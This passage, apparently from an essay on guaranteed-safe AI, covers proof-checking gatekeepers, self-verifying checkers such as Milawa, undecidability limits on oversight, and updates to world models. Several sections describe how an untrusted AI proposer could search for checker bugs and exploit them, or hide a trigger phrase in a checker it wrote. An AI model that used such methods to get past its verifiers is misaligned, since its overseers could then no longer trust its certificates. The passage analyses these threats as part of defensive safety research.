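*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the same kind of reasoning to argue that no program can always tell whether an AI will cause harm. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) disputes how widely this reasoning applies. It finds that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether one can decide if a machine is intelligent, contained or moral. Some of these traits may depend on more than what a program computes. For example, whether a machine is contained depends partly on the box. But this objection doesn't apply to the battery, where safety depends on the commands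 the controller sends.

Real computers have limited memory, so Turing's result does not strictly apply to them. Agarwal accepts this in *No Certificate for Alignment* (2026) for today's language models, which have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision. For them, the obstacle is how long checking takes. Even simple questions about ordinary neural networks are NP-hard, so every known general method can take exponentially long in the worst case. A machine with a million bits of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, too many for a checker to examine.

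### Systems that rewrite themselves

A single-author preprint of June 2026 extends Rice's theorem to self-modification. It doesn't yet seem to have drawn a published reply.

The preprint treats self-modification as an operator Φ, a computable rule that takes any program and returns its next version. Applying Φ again and again produces the system's whole history. The main theorem concerns whether a program and its next version have the same safety status, meaning that both are safe or both are unsafe. It makes three assumptions:

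- The behaviour of the new version depends only on the behaviour of the old one, however somebody wrote the code.
- Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe.
- A program that never gives any output counts as unsafe, and Φ leaves it unsafe.

The status therefore changes for some programs and not for others. Whether it changes depends on what the program does, so by Rice's theorem no procedure can decide this for every program.

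The preprint then makes the stronger claim that no algorithm can decide whether a system's next version will be safe, even if the current version is known to be safe. If so, lasting certification would be possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, which the preprint calls narrow.

This doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem covers all programs, and its proof depends on those whose current safety is unknown. In the preprint's own example, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and Φ turns every program into one that answers at most one input. If the current version is safe, the next version never is, so a one-line program that always replies "no" would correctly judge whether the next version of any safe program is safe.

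A different example supports the preprint's claim for some kinds of self-modification. Suppose a controller follows the default schedule today, stores the code of H without running it, and rewrites itself as Q at midnight. The current version is safe, but Q is safe only if H never stops, and no procedure can decide that for every H.

Even so, a system can keep its certificate while it changes, because a proof about a fixed limiter or runtime gatekeeper covers every later version of the network behind it. The preprint says that its theorem may not apply when designers allow only a fixed set of changes, but that this restriction gives up some self-improvement.

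### The regress of supervisors

If no simple checker can judge a general AI, another AI might supervise it. But somebody would then have to check the supervisor.

Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, had already raised this problem for verifiers of every kind, including mathematicians and computer programs. People can trust a proof only as far as they trust the person or program that checked it. A second verifier can check the first, and so on, but the chain never reaches certainty. In practice it usually ends with a human, whose mind nobody knows how to verify. Having a verifier check itself doesn't solve the problem, because a faulty one could report that it is correct. Yampolskiy concludes that AI is unverifiable too, since an AI can serve as a verifier.

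By this standard, nobody has fully verified a proof in school arithmetic either. A bound on the chance of error can be enough for guaranteed-safe AI, and Yampolskiy agrees that more checking can provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". If five checkers each wrongly accept one faulty proof in a thousand, and their errors are independent, all five will accept the same faulty proof only once in 10¹⁵ cases. They would still fail together if the fault were in the theory T or the world model they share.

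The 2026 preprint states the regress as a theorem about scalable oversight, in which people use AI systems to help supervise more capable ones. It argues that a supervisor able to check everything a general AI might do must itself be a general AI. If that supervisor also modifies itself, nobody can decide in general whether it will remain reliable. Adding another supervisor only moves the problem up a level. A weaker supervisor would watch only part of the AI's behaviour, so it could miss a dangerous change.

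A gatekeeper that checks proofs avoids both difficulties. The preprint assumes that a weaker verifier sees only how a system behaves on a finite list of inputs, but a short proof about the code can cover infinitely many. The checker can also be far simpler than the AI that finds the proof, and it doesn't have to modify itself. The chain then ends with a small, fixed program and the people who trust it, although proving that program sound has its own difficulties.

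Yampolskiy also quotes Gerwin Klein, who led the verification of seL4, as saying that if a system's behaviour is truly unexpected, nobody can verify that it is safe. A 2026 article, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that powerful enough AI models will be unpredictable. But people can in principle still prove some things about a system they cannot predict, such as that Deep Blue will make only legal moves.

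### A gatekeeper can refuse

Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every program. A gatekeeper doesn't need one, because it can refuse any program that lacks a valid proof, including some that are safe.

Agarwal describes the choice as a trilemma. A verifier can be any two of sound (it never approves an unsafe system), complete (it never rejects a safe one) and tractable (it always finishes in a reasonable time), but not all three. Guaranteed-safe AI can give up completeness and keep the other two. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, doubts that anyone can guarantee alignment in open-ended use, but also points out that these are worst-case results, which don't show that every restricted system is hard to verify.

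The controller Q is a small example of a safe program that a gatekeeper refuses. Let H check the proofs in T one by one and stop if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If T is consistent, H never stops, so Q follows the default schedule forever and is safe. But to prove Q safe, T would have to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out, so the gatekeeper refuses Q.

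The designers could add an axiom stating that T is consistent. The gatekeeper would then accept Q but reject a similar controller that searches for contradictions in the enlarged theory.

No sound theory can prove the safety of every safe controller of this type. Suppose T could. A checker could then simulate a controller while searching for a proof in T that it is safe. It would eventually find either an overcharge or a proof, so it could decide whether each such controller is safe, which Turing's result rules out.

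Agarwal's own example of a wrongly refused system is less of a problem for a gatekeeper. Each system in the example outputs 1 if its input, a number between 0 and 1, is above a threshold θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A verifier that tests only the inputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on through 0.9 gets the same nine answers from a system with θ = 0.04 and one with θ = 0.06, so to be safe it must refuse both. But one more test at 0.05 would distinguish them, and a verifier that can read the code can look up θ.

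The battery's owner loses nothing if the gatekeeper refuses Q, because a programmer could delete the background search and leave a controller that behaves exactly the same and is easy to prove safe. A proposer can make this kind of change to get approval, since it chooses which of many equivalent programs to submit.

### Accepting only systems that halt

Melo and colleagues also argue that people can build provably aligned AI without a general test. They would start with components that have a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. They would also require every system to reach a final state after a finite number of steps.

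An ordinary feed-forward neural network meets the second requirement because it does a fixed amount of calculation for each input. If its inputs have a fixed size, a checker could in principle try every possible input. But a controller that reads 96 prices of 16 bits each has 2¹⁵³⁶ possible inputs, or about 10⁴⁶². Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this is impractical to search. They suggest replacing any output that breaks the rules with an acceptable one, much as a runtime gatekeeper does.

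Even if a language model is guaranteed to stop after every answer, an agent that keeps calling it in a loop may never stop. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a counter that forces the whole system into a final state. They also suggest keeping the number of final states small, perhaps about 32, so that human specialists could examine each one.

Even if every run halts, the system also needs a limit on its total lifetime. Suppose a version of Q runs once a day, and on day n it runs H for n steps, outputs a schedule and stops. Because the number of runs has no limit, deciding whether all the schedules are safe is still as hard as deciding whether H ever stops. If the original Q had to shut down after a year, it would run only 35,040 steps of H, and a checker could run those steps itself before approving Q.

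The 2026 preprint objects that although a checker can exhaustively search any particular finite computer, checking every possible finite computer at once is still undecidable. This objection matters less for a gatekeeper that approves a controller for one known computer. There, the more serious obstacle is usually the time an exhaustive search takes.

Melo and colleagues also propose a utility function in which the penalty for running eventually exceeds any possible reward. This would make the system stop only if it actually maximised that function, and they warn that a trained model may pursue a different objective from the one its designers gave it. A counter the system cannot alter is a better safeguard. It should also cover anything the system installs.

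### Where the argument still applies

A certificate for one version of a system does not necessarily cover the next. A gatekeeper can require a new proof each time, but the new version must then wait until the check finishes. If a check takes six hours, a system that could improve itself every hour can make only four approved changes a day. If the system runs the new version without waiting, it acts without a certificate in the meantime.

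The gatekeeper may also refuse systems that people want. Rice's theorem does not show how many, but Löb's theorem gives one example, since Payor's original program B refuses an exact copy of itself. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) describes a related conflict. It defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, a trusted system as one that people assume to be safe, and AGI as a system that always matches or exceeds human ability. It proves that, under these strict definitions, no system can be all three.

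The part of Q that prevented a proof was useless, so a programmer could easily repair Q by deleting it. That repair may not work for a general agent that chooses its own projects and rewrites its own methods, because the parts that are hardest to prove safe may be the ones that make it useful.

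## Whether a gatekeeper can approve a change to its own verifier

A verifier is much easier to reason about than a general agent, because it only accepts or rejects proofs. If an untrusted proposer offers a replacement verifier, the gatekeeper can sometimes approve it using an ordinary proof in its present theory, T. Whether this is possible depends on whether the replacement checks the same theory faster, allows new kinds of proof step, or accepts proofs from stronger axioms.

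### A faster checker for the same theory

Suppose the certificate for a battery schedule uses the same lemma about charging losses 96 times, once for each quarter-hour. The old checker goes through the lemma's 1,000-step proof every time, for a total of 96,000 steps. The proposer offers a new checker that goes through the proof once, stores the lemma in a table and looks it up the other 95 times.

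To approve the new checker, the gatekeeper needs a proof in T that:

for every claim φ and every file x, if the new checker accepts x as a proof of φ, then some file p exists that the old checker would accept as a proof of φ.

Any file that the new checker accepts can be converted into one that the old checker would accept by replacing each look-up, starting with the first, with the full proof of the stored lemma. The converted file is longer but has no look-ups.

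This argument is about rearranging symbols, so it works whether or not φ is true. In the earlier notation, the gatekeeper proves "if the new checker accepts a proof of φ, then □φ". The gatekeeper would need the reflection principle only if it also had to conclude φ itself.

Trying to write such a proof can also expose a bad shortcut. Suppose the new checker saves memory by storing only a 32-bit fingerprint of each lemma. There are only about 4.3 billion possible fingerprints, so an ordinary computer could find a false lemma with the same fingerprint as a proven one. The new checker would then accept the false lemma. The argument above fails at that look-up, because the table holds no proof of the false lemma to replace the look-up with.

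People already write checkers with shortcuts. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental checker for Lean, a widely used programming language and proof checker. The checker skips part of the work of comparing two expressions. That part is redundant if both expressions are well-typed, meaning that every function in them receives the kind of input it expects. In tests, the checker rejected all 49 bad proofs and accepted 100 of the 102 good ones. A gatekeeper would still need a proof that the checker uses the shortcut only on well-typed expressions, since 49 bad proofs are a small sample of what a capable proposer might submit.

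### A new rule of inference

A derived rule lets a proof cover several old steps in one. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, give a simple example from Milawa, a theorem prover that can replace its own proof checker. The new rule turns a proof of "A or B" into a proof of "B or A". Milawa's first checker has no such rule, but it has two others. One allows "not-A or A" as a step for any A. The other, called cut, takes "A or B" and "not-A or C" and concludes "B or C". Together they do the same job:

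1. A or B (already proved).
2. Not-A or A (the first rule).
3. B or A (cut, with A in place of C).

Any proof that uses the new rule could use these steps instead. The rule is therefore a conservative change, meaning that the verifier still accepts only what the old theory could prove. A faster checker for the same theory is conservative for the same reason, and the gatekeeper has to prove the same kind of statement about both.

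Some harmless-looking changes are not conservative. Suppose a patch lets people define a function in terms of itself without proving that the calculation ends. Somebody could then define f(x) as f(x) + 1, which gives f(0) = f(0) + 1. But the theory already proves that no number equals itself plus one, and with that contradiction the verifier could prove any schedule safe. Milawa therefore requires a proof of termination before it accepts a recursive definition.

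A change can also be conservative without T being able to prove it. For example, a rule might accept φ whenever T proves that a proof of φ exists. If T is sound, the proof does exist, so the rule adds no theorems. But T cannot prove this, and the gatekeeper rejects the rule for the same reason that Payor's program B′ rejects program C. Milawa's derived rules avoid this problem because each comes with a procedure for writing out the longer proof.

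### A stronger theory

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic and has machine-checkable proofs can prove its own consistency. Suppose the proposer offers a verifier for T⁺, which is T plus the axiom "T is consistent". The controller Q overcharges the battery only if it finds a contradiction in T. The present gatekeeper has to refuse Q, but the new verifier would accept it, so the change is not conservative.

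The gatekeeper cannot prove that T⁺ is consistent. T⁺ contains all of T's axioms, so T can prove that any contradiction in T is also a contradiction in T⁺. If T proved that T⁺ was consistent, it would therefore also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Proving T⁺ sound is at least as hard, since a sound theory cannot contain a contradiction. The same argument applies to every theory that includes T, and to T itself, so the gatekeeper cannot prove that its present verifier is sound either.

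This doesn't rule out every new axiom. Gödel showed that adding the axiom of choice (the C in ZFC) to the other axioms of set theory cannot introduce a contradiction unless one is already there. His method also shows that any claim about whole numbers that can be proved with the axiom can be proved without it. Limits on a digital controller's commands can be written as claims about whole numbers. A gatekeeper that checks only such claims could approve the axiom of choice as a conservative change, even though the axiom makes new facts about infinite sets provable.

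Somebody outside the gatekeeper has to decide whether to accept T⁺. An engineer who believes T's axioms already has good reason to believe that T is consistent, so accepting the new axiom takes little extra faith. But the engineer would make that judgement without a certificate.

### Why conservative changes avoid the tiling problem

The old gatekeeper's rule is to release an output only if T proves that it is safe. After a conservative change, the new gatekeeper still follows that rule, so the old one can approve the change without proving that the rule leads to safe outputs. In the chocolate example, program B failed because it needed that kind of proof about its successor. Payor's redefinition of "good" also avoids the need for one.

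The definition of guaranteed-safe AI by Dalrymple and colleagues has no rule for replacing a verifier. One such rule is to allow only conservative changes, meaning that if the new verifier accepts a certificate for a claim, the old verifier would have accepted some certificate for the same claim, relative to the same world model and specification. The old guarantee therefore applies to the new verifier's outputs too.

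The engineers who chose T still have to trust that when T proves that a proof exists, the proof does exist. Believing that T is consistent isn't enough. Let T⁻ be T plus the axiom "T is inconsistent". If T is consistent, this axiom is false, but T⁻ is still consistent because T cannot disprove the axiom. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so T⁻ proves that every claim has a proof in T⁻. A gatekeeper that reasoned in T⁻ could then prove that a checker accepting every file was conservative, and install it.

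A conservative change can also affect what a gatekeeper releases in practice. In *Milawa*, a summary of a talk about the prover, Moore explains that a trusted checker could check the longer proof, "resource constraints aside". A gatekeeper with limited memory blocks outputs whose proofs are too long for it, and a faster checker lets some of them through. If exploiting a flaw in T or the world model takes an enormous proof, a faster checker may let a proposer exploit it.

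### Milawa

Jared Davis built Milawa for his doctoral dissertation, *A self-verifying theorem prover* (2009). He started with a checker simple enough for people to judge by reading it. Milawa's trusted core, or kernel, is 1,700 lines of the programming language Lisp, and this first checker takes up about 800 of them. A command called "switch" replaces the checker in four steps:

1. The user defines a new checker as a function in Milawa's logic, with a proof that it always terminates.
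2. The user writes a "fidelity claim", which states that whenever the new checker accepts a proof, the first checker would accept some proof of the same formula.
3. The checker now in use checks a proof of the fidelity claim.
4. If the proof is valid, the kernel uses the new checker from then on.

Davis used this command to move from Level 1, the first checker, to Level 11. Level 2 adds 26 simple rules, including one that turns "A or B" into "B or A" and another that replaces eight primitive steps. Later levels add reasoning about equality, splitting a problem into cases, and simplifying expressions with theorems already proved. The Level 11 checker can apply a series of proof-finding methods as a single step, so it is itself a theorem prover.

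Davis could not go straight from Level 1 to Level 11, because the fully written-out proof would have been too large. Even the proof for Level 2 had 4,188 theorems and took up 1.7 gigabytes, although about 80 per cent of the definitions and theorems were general groundwork. The whole series came to 13,563 theorems and 8.4 gigabytes.

The new levels made a large practical difference. Davis and Myreen report that an attempt to construct one moderately difficult proof at Level 1 failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. Checking the proof took almost nine hours at Level 2 and less than three minutes at Level 11.

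Much of the software that helped Davis find these proofs was untrusted. He planned them in a separate theorem prover, then built them with an interface that lets the user skip proofs or add arbitrary axioms. This did no harm because the kernel checked the finished proofs. An untrusted AI could likewise help find proofs for a gatekeeper.

The fidelity claim doesn't guarantee that a new checker is useful. Davis and Myreen point out that installing a checker that rejects everything would be safe. A gatekeeper with such a checker would run the default battery schedule forever, because the checker would also reject any new proof that supported replacing it. A gatekeeper should therefore also require a proof that the new checker accepts everything the old one did and finishes within a fixed time limit. Milawa's levels keep all the earlier proof steps, though the kernel doesn't require this.

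### From the kernel to the machine code

Each later level is only as trustworthy as Level 1. Davis and Myreen went on to verify the kernel with HOL4, a separate proof checker based on higher-order logic. They proved three things:

- Milawa's logic proves only true formulas.
- The kernel's code follows that logic, even after a switch to a new checker.
- Jitawa, a program they wrote to run Milawa, executes the kernel correctly on a mathematical model of an x86 processor.

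Together these show that Milawa never prints a false formula as a theorem, whatever input it receives, although it may stop with an error message. Jitawa consists of about 8,200 verified machine instructions, and a small unverified program starts it. Building and verifying the whole system took about four person-years. Jitawa took five days to run through all of Milawa's levels, about eight times as long as an ordinary Lisp system.

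The verification uncovered two small bugs in the kernel. Davis and Myreen don't see how anyone could have used either to prove a falsehood. But Davis had written the kernel to be obviously correct, many careful people had read it, and both bugs appeared in his dissertation. Guaranteed-safe AI also relies on people understanding a few hundred lines of checker code, so these bugs are a reason to want a proof about those lines as well.

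### Checking a checker from a stronger theory

HOL4 could prove Milawa's logic sound because HOL4's logic is stronger. If a gatekeeper used higher-order logic, its designers would need an even stronger logic to prove the gatekeeper's logic sound.

*Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (Harrison, 2006) uses HOL Light, a relative of HOL4 with a kernel of about 400 lines, to verify a detailed model of that kernel. Gödel's theorem prevented Harrison from verifying exactly the same logic he was using for the proof, so he proved two slightly different results, which Davis and Myreen describe. HOL Light can prove that its ordinary logic is consistent if it is given one extra axiom, and without that axiom it can still prove the consistency of a version of its logic that lacks one of the usual axioms.

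Both results are useful even though neither is a system certifying itself, because either proof would probably expose a coding mistake in an ordinary rule, such as the rule for substituting one expression for another. Harrison left out the part of the kernel that accepts new definitions. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, added that part and also verified an implementation in the programming language CakeML.

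In their HOL4 work, Fallenstein and Kumar had to assume a large cardinal because they wanted to infer φ from a proof that φ has a proof. Milawa needs no such assumption because its fidelity claim doesn't require that inference. According to MIRI, the most important difficulty in the HOL4 work that the earlier theory had not revealed came from polymorphism, a HOL feature that lets one definition apply to many types of object.

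### What a proof about the code leaves out

A fidelity claim is about a mathematical function, while the gatekeeper's computer runs machine code. Milawa connects the two by passing each definition both to the logic and to Jitawa, which compiles it with a compiler covered by the HOL4 proof. The kernel stops users from redefining its own functions, so they can't prove something about one program and then install another under the same name.

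The language a new checker is written in also affects what must be proved about it. A checker written in Milawa's logic can only calculate an answer. It has no command for printing, so it cannot itself print a message saying that a false statement is a theorem. If a gatekeeper allowed new checkers to open files or change memory elsewhere in the program, it would also need a proof about how they used those abilities.

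In a more ordinary system, the compiler might translate a correct checker incorrectly. The parser, which turns a file into formulas, might read a limit of 45 °C as 450 °C, and the checker would then verify a valid proof of the wrong claim. An engineer might install a later version than the one the proof covers. Each error needs its own remedy, such as a verified compiler, a proof about the parser, or an automatic comparison between the installed file and the approved one.

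Davis and Myreen list the remaining reasons to doubt Milawa. HOL4 might have a bug, or the computer that ran it might have made an error. A real processor might not behave like their model of it. The operating system might fail to protect Milawa from other programs. Their definition of a true formula might contain a mistake, so that the theorem doesn't mean what they intended.

Trail of Bits, a security company, recently found a flaw in this surrounding code in Lean while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean apparently accepting a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The flaw was in how Lean extracts part of a piece of text, and it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The kernel's rules of inference were sound on this point. A gatekeeper should therefore treat an update to its text-handling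 code as a change to its verifier, however routine the update looks.

### Checkers under attack by AI systems

In July 2026, people using AI also found flaws in Lean's kernel itself. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits the discovery of the first flaw to Patrick Hulin, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. This flaw let a malicious program running alongside the kernel get any claim accepted. It did not affect Lean's recommended method for checking untrusted proofs.

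That method also failed to catch the second flaw. According to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an apparent AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known unsolved problem about repeatedly applying a simple rule to a whole number, on 25 July. The disproof was false and relied on an error in how the kernel handled one complicated kind of definition. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and Lean's developers published a fix within about an hour.

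Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* adds that the false proof also passed nanoda, an independent checker for Lean. Nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug, but Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that nanoda had an unrelated one and that a single proof could exploit both.

In 2006, Harrison described a more relaxed view that bugs in theorem provers are unlikely to produce apparent proofs of real results. That is reasonable when the people writing proofs are honest, because an accidental mistake rarely triggers a bug that lets the proof pass. But an untrusted proposer could search for a bug first and then write a proof that exploits it.

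This also weakens the case for relying on several checkers, though using several still helps. The earlier figure of one failure in 10¹⁵ cases for five checkers assumed that they make mistakes at random, but a proposer may search for flaws. If each checker independently has a 30 per cent chance of containing a flaw that the proposer can find, the chance that all five do is about 1 in 400. A proposer that found all five flaws might be able to exploit them in the same file.

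A fidelity proof is better protection, because it covers every file anyone could submit, including files written to deceive the checker. It also works when an AI wrote the checker. If the AI had hidden a trigger in the code, such as a phrase that made the checker accept anything, the fidelity claim would be false and a sound theory could not prove it. The AI can also write the proof, as long as the old checker verifies it. The competition results that support vibecheck, the AI-written neural-network verifier, are much weaker evidence.

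The designers can often leave the checker unchanged and improve the program that finds proofs. Davis and Myreen note that many automated reasoning tools can already write out a proof for a small separate program to check. I expect this to be the better choice until the proofs become too long to check, as happened at Milawa's first level.

When the gatekeeper does need a new checker, approving it deserves more care than approving a schedule. If a flaw in the old checker lets through a false certificate, the gatekeeper releases one unsafe schedule, but if it lets through a false fidelity proof, the gatekeeper may install a checker that accepts every later certificate. Repairing the old checker won't undo that. The engineers should keep the old checker and the fidelity proof so that when somebody finds a bug in the old checker, they can repair it and recheck the proof.

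## Whether a gatekeeper can approve changes to its specification or world model

A gatekeeper can approve a new checker by proving that the old theory supports everything the new checker accepts. It has no independent standard for a new specification or world model, because it uses the current ones to decide whether anything is safe. Suppose a patch raises the battery's upper limit from 9 to 9.5 MWh. Some of the schedules it allows will take the battery past 9 MWh, so the patch is unsafe by the present specification, even if the engineers originally set the limit too low. A correction to the battery's assumed efficiency has the same problem, because the gatekeeper would have to check it using the figures the patch is meant to correct.

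### Four directions of change

In the earlier notation, the gatekeeper releases a schedule y if S(w, y) holds for every behaviour w in the world model's set M. A patch can make S stricter or looser and M wider or narrower.

Suppose the battery holds between 2.0 and 2.1 MWh at 10:00, and a schedule charges it at 4 MW for seven quarter-hours. The battery receives 7 MWh and, at 92 to 96 per cent efficiency, stores 6.44 to 6.72 MWh. At 11:45 it therefore holds between 8.44 and 8.82 MWh, which is under the 9 MWh limit, so the gatekeeper releases the schedule.

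If a patch makes the specification stricter by lowering the limit to 8.5 MWh, this schedule no longer passes. The gatekeeper can approve the patch with a very short proof, because a stricter specification allows nothing that the old one barred. But the new specification may be impossible to meet. If the battery already holds 8.7 MWh when the patch takes effect, it exceeds the new limit immediately, whatever the gatekeeper does. The gatekeeper should therefore also require a proof that the safe default meets the new specification from the battery's current state.

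A patch might instead widen the model, for example by allowing an efficiency of 90 to 99 per cent because the owner plans to add newer cells. The schedule could now leave the battery with anything from 8.30 to 9.03 MWh, so the gatekeeper refuses the schedule. The wider model covers more of what a real battery might do, and any proof that holds for it also holds for the old model, so the patch admits no new schedules. However, the gatekeeper has to prove every old certificate again. If a running controller loses its certificate, the backup has to take over.

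Narrowing the efficiency range to 94 to 95 per cent has the opposite effect. All the old certificates remain valid, and some schedules that used to fail now pass. One of them adds an eighth quarter-hour at 1 MW, for a total of 7.25 MWh. With this schedule, the battery could reach 9.06 MWh under the old model but at most 8.99 MWh under the new one. If the real battery sometimes stores 96 per cent, it can still reach 9.06 MWh with a valid certificate, so somebody has to measure its efficiency.

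Finally, a patch could loosen the specification by raising the limit to 9.5 MWh. The old certificates again remain valid, and the longer schedule passes without any change to the model. Engineers can measure how much faster the cells wear out and estimate the added risk of fire. Suppose they find that the yearly chance of a fire rises from one in 100,000 to one in 20,000, while the owner earns another £40,000. The neighbours share the risk but receive none of the income. Deciding whether to accept the patch then requires a value judgement, which engineers cannot settle with better measurements.

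The same reasoning applies when the model contains sets of probabilities, as long as the gatekeeper always uses the worst case in the set.

Many patches combine these changes. Moving the efficiency range from 92–96 to 93–97 per cent widens it at the top and narrows it at the bottom. The gatekeeper can split this patch by first widening the range to 92–97, which it can approve by proof, and then narrowing it to 93–97. The engineers then need evidence only that the efficiency is never between 92 and 93 per cent. The gatekeeper can split any change of model this way by first combining the old and new sets of behaviours. For a change of specification, it first enforces both versions together and then drops the old one.

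### Comparing models that describe different things

A new model may also track different quantities from the old one, such as the temperature of each of a thousand cells instead of only the highest temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues relate such models using sound abstractions. A simple model soundly abstracts a detailed one if every change the detailed model allows has a matching change in the simple model. Here, each list of a thousand temperatures corresponds to its highest value. If every change has a match, a certificate about the hottest cell in the simple model also holds in the detailed one.

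The gatekeeper can prove this relation between two models, but not between a model and a physical battery. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the most ambitious designs could use models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics. They point out that questions such as whether a molecule is toxic would still depend on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't supply.

A model can also become so narrow that it allows no behaviour. If a typing error requires the efficiency to be at least 95 per cent and at most 94, no behaviour meets both conditions. Every claim about "every behaviour in M" is then true, and the gatekeeper would certify any schedule. It should therefore require at least one example of a behaviour that the new model allows, preferably a recording from the real battery. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes automatic checks for empty claims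 of this kind. It also reports that current tools lack the understanding of meaning needed to find many other defects in formal statements.

### Narrowing a model with evidence

Sometimes a narrower model follows from the old model and an observation. Suppose that in the old model the battery's efficiency is constant and is 92, 93, 94, 95 or 96 per cent. If the battery receives 1 MWh and an accurate meter shows that it stored 0.94 MWh, the efficiency must be 94 per cent. The gatekeeper can work this out without relying on the proposer's judgement.

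Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, built a learning method on this idea. Each of their models consists of equations for the environment, a control program, and a proof that the program keeps the modelled system safe. What they call a "verification-preserving model update" changes a model and its proof together. For example, an update can add noise to the equations, turn a stationary obstacle into a moving one, or fit new equations to recorded data. Designers use such updates to prepare a set of possible models in advance. While the system runs, it repeats three steps:

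1. It drops any model that doesn't fit the latest observation.
2. It finds the actions that are safe under every remaining model.
3. It takes one of them.

Fulton and Platzer prove that the system stays safe if one of the original models is accurate. Observations always fit the accurate model, so the system never drops it, and every action the system takes is safe under it. The proof also requires that, at every step, at least one action is safe under all the remaining models. If every original model is wrong, the theorem does not guarantee safety. The updates ensure that a proof still exists, but they don't show that the new model is true.

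The method was tested on a simulated cruise control in which an unknown factor changed the effect of the car's acceleration. Over 1,000 training episodes, the car crashed 204 fewer times than with an earlier method and earned more reward. Another version favours safe actions that help distinguish between the models, so that it can drop wrong ones sooner.

The unknown factor stayed the same throughout each episode, so the system could learn from what it had already seen. The battery's efficiency may not stay the same. If the old model allows any efficiency from 92 to 96 per cent in each quarter-hour, a year of readings at 94 doesn't rule out 96 tomorrow. To narrow the model, the engineers would have to add an assumption, such as that efficiency changes slowly, and find evidence for it.

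Statistical tests can provide some of that evidence. To be 95 per cent confident that the efficiency leaves the new range in fewer than one quarter-hour in 10,000, the engineers need about 30,000 independent readings, all within that range. Collecting them takes about ten months of continuous charging or discharging, and the readings would be weak evidence about older cells or a hotter summer. For learned models, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest instead checking whether the learning system gives enough weight to models that scientists have already published.

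A world model's accuracy in ordinary conditions is weak evidence that it will be accurate for schedules chosen by a capable proposer. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, explains that a system searching for the best action tends to favour actions whose results its model overestimates. A model that is right in 99.99 per cent of ordinary quarter-hours could therefore be wrong in many of the quarter-hours that the proposer picks. The survey also warns that a model can be good enough for a task while omitting something that matters for safety. For example, a model trained to predict the battery's income might miss an overheating cell until the cell fails.

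Delgrange proposes agents that keep checking how far they can trust their own models. In his example, a delivery robot's model predicts that an unused shortcut through a warehouse is safe, although the robot has no data about forklifts there. The verifier should mark that route as uncertified. Delgrange builds on a method called safe policy improvement, in which an agent accepts a new policy only if it is provably better under every model that fits the data. The method works in small problems with a fixed set of data, but he acknowledges that it needs a lot of data and doesn't yet scale.

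Delgrange would also let a language model write a new specification and a new world model when, for example, somebody blocks a corridor. A verifier would check one against the other and return any counterexamples. This part is a research agenda that no experiment has tested yet, and he warns that drift in the specification could make errors worse. If the same language model writes both, it could make the same mistake in both, and the verifier would find that they agree.

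### The dispute over models of the real world

Fulton and Platzer's safety theorem requires at least one accurate starting model. Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed-safe AI, doubts that anyone can build good enough models of the most serious dangers. For example, he argues against expecting a provably safe DNA synthesis machine, because predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating a whole human body molecule by molecule. Hatfield-Dodds also doesn't believe that anyone can build a model broad enough to be certain to cover reality and still narrow enough to allow useful proofs.

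Nora Ammann replies that a model doesn't have to be precise to be correct. For example, a model can be correct that a temperature will stay below 50 °C without predicting the exact temperature. To show that a virus cannot infect people, she would compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model only a tiny patch of cell membrane. This check would also bar some useful gene therapies, which is the usual drawback of a model with wide bounds.

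She answers the claim that a safety proof requires exact prediction, but someone still has to establish that the wide model is true. The virus check, for instance, depends on the biological claim that a virus has no other way into a cell.

People are even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues would represent a person by a set of possible behaviours and require the specification to hold for all of them. This could work for the battery if the model lets local demand take any value from 0 to 3 MW. It would work badly for an AI that writes messages, because a set wide enough to include every possible reader would include some who react dangerously to almost anything. The gatekeeper would then refuse nearly every message. Hatfield-Dodds's objection seems right in such cases.

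Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This is only partly reassuring, because a gatekeeper needs limits that hold for everything it might release, and an attacker needs accurate predictions about only one plan that works. The AI's knowledge may also be stored in weights that nobody can interpret.

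Checking a system while it runs can be useful even when there is a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model and a runtime check can show that the model is wrong. Fulton and Platzer give each model a monitor that detects any observed change the model doesn't allow. Hatfield-Dodds also supports runtime checks, but says there would be no point in them if the guarantee were real.

How much this helps depends on how accurate the instruments are. Suppose a patch has narrowed the model's range for the battery's efficiency to 94–95 per cent, but the true figure is 96. In each quarter-hour at 4 MW, the battery stores at least 0.01 MWh more than the model allows. A meter accurate to 0.001 MWh would reveal the error by 10:15, well before the battery reached its limit. A meter that can be wrong by 0.1 MWh might never reveal it, because the longer schedule adds only about 0.07 MWh more than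 the model allows, and the battery could then pass 9 MWh without warning.

### Reviewing a change to the specification

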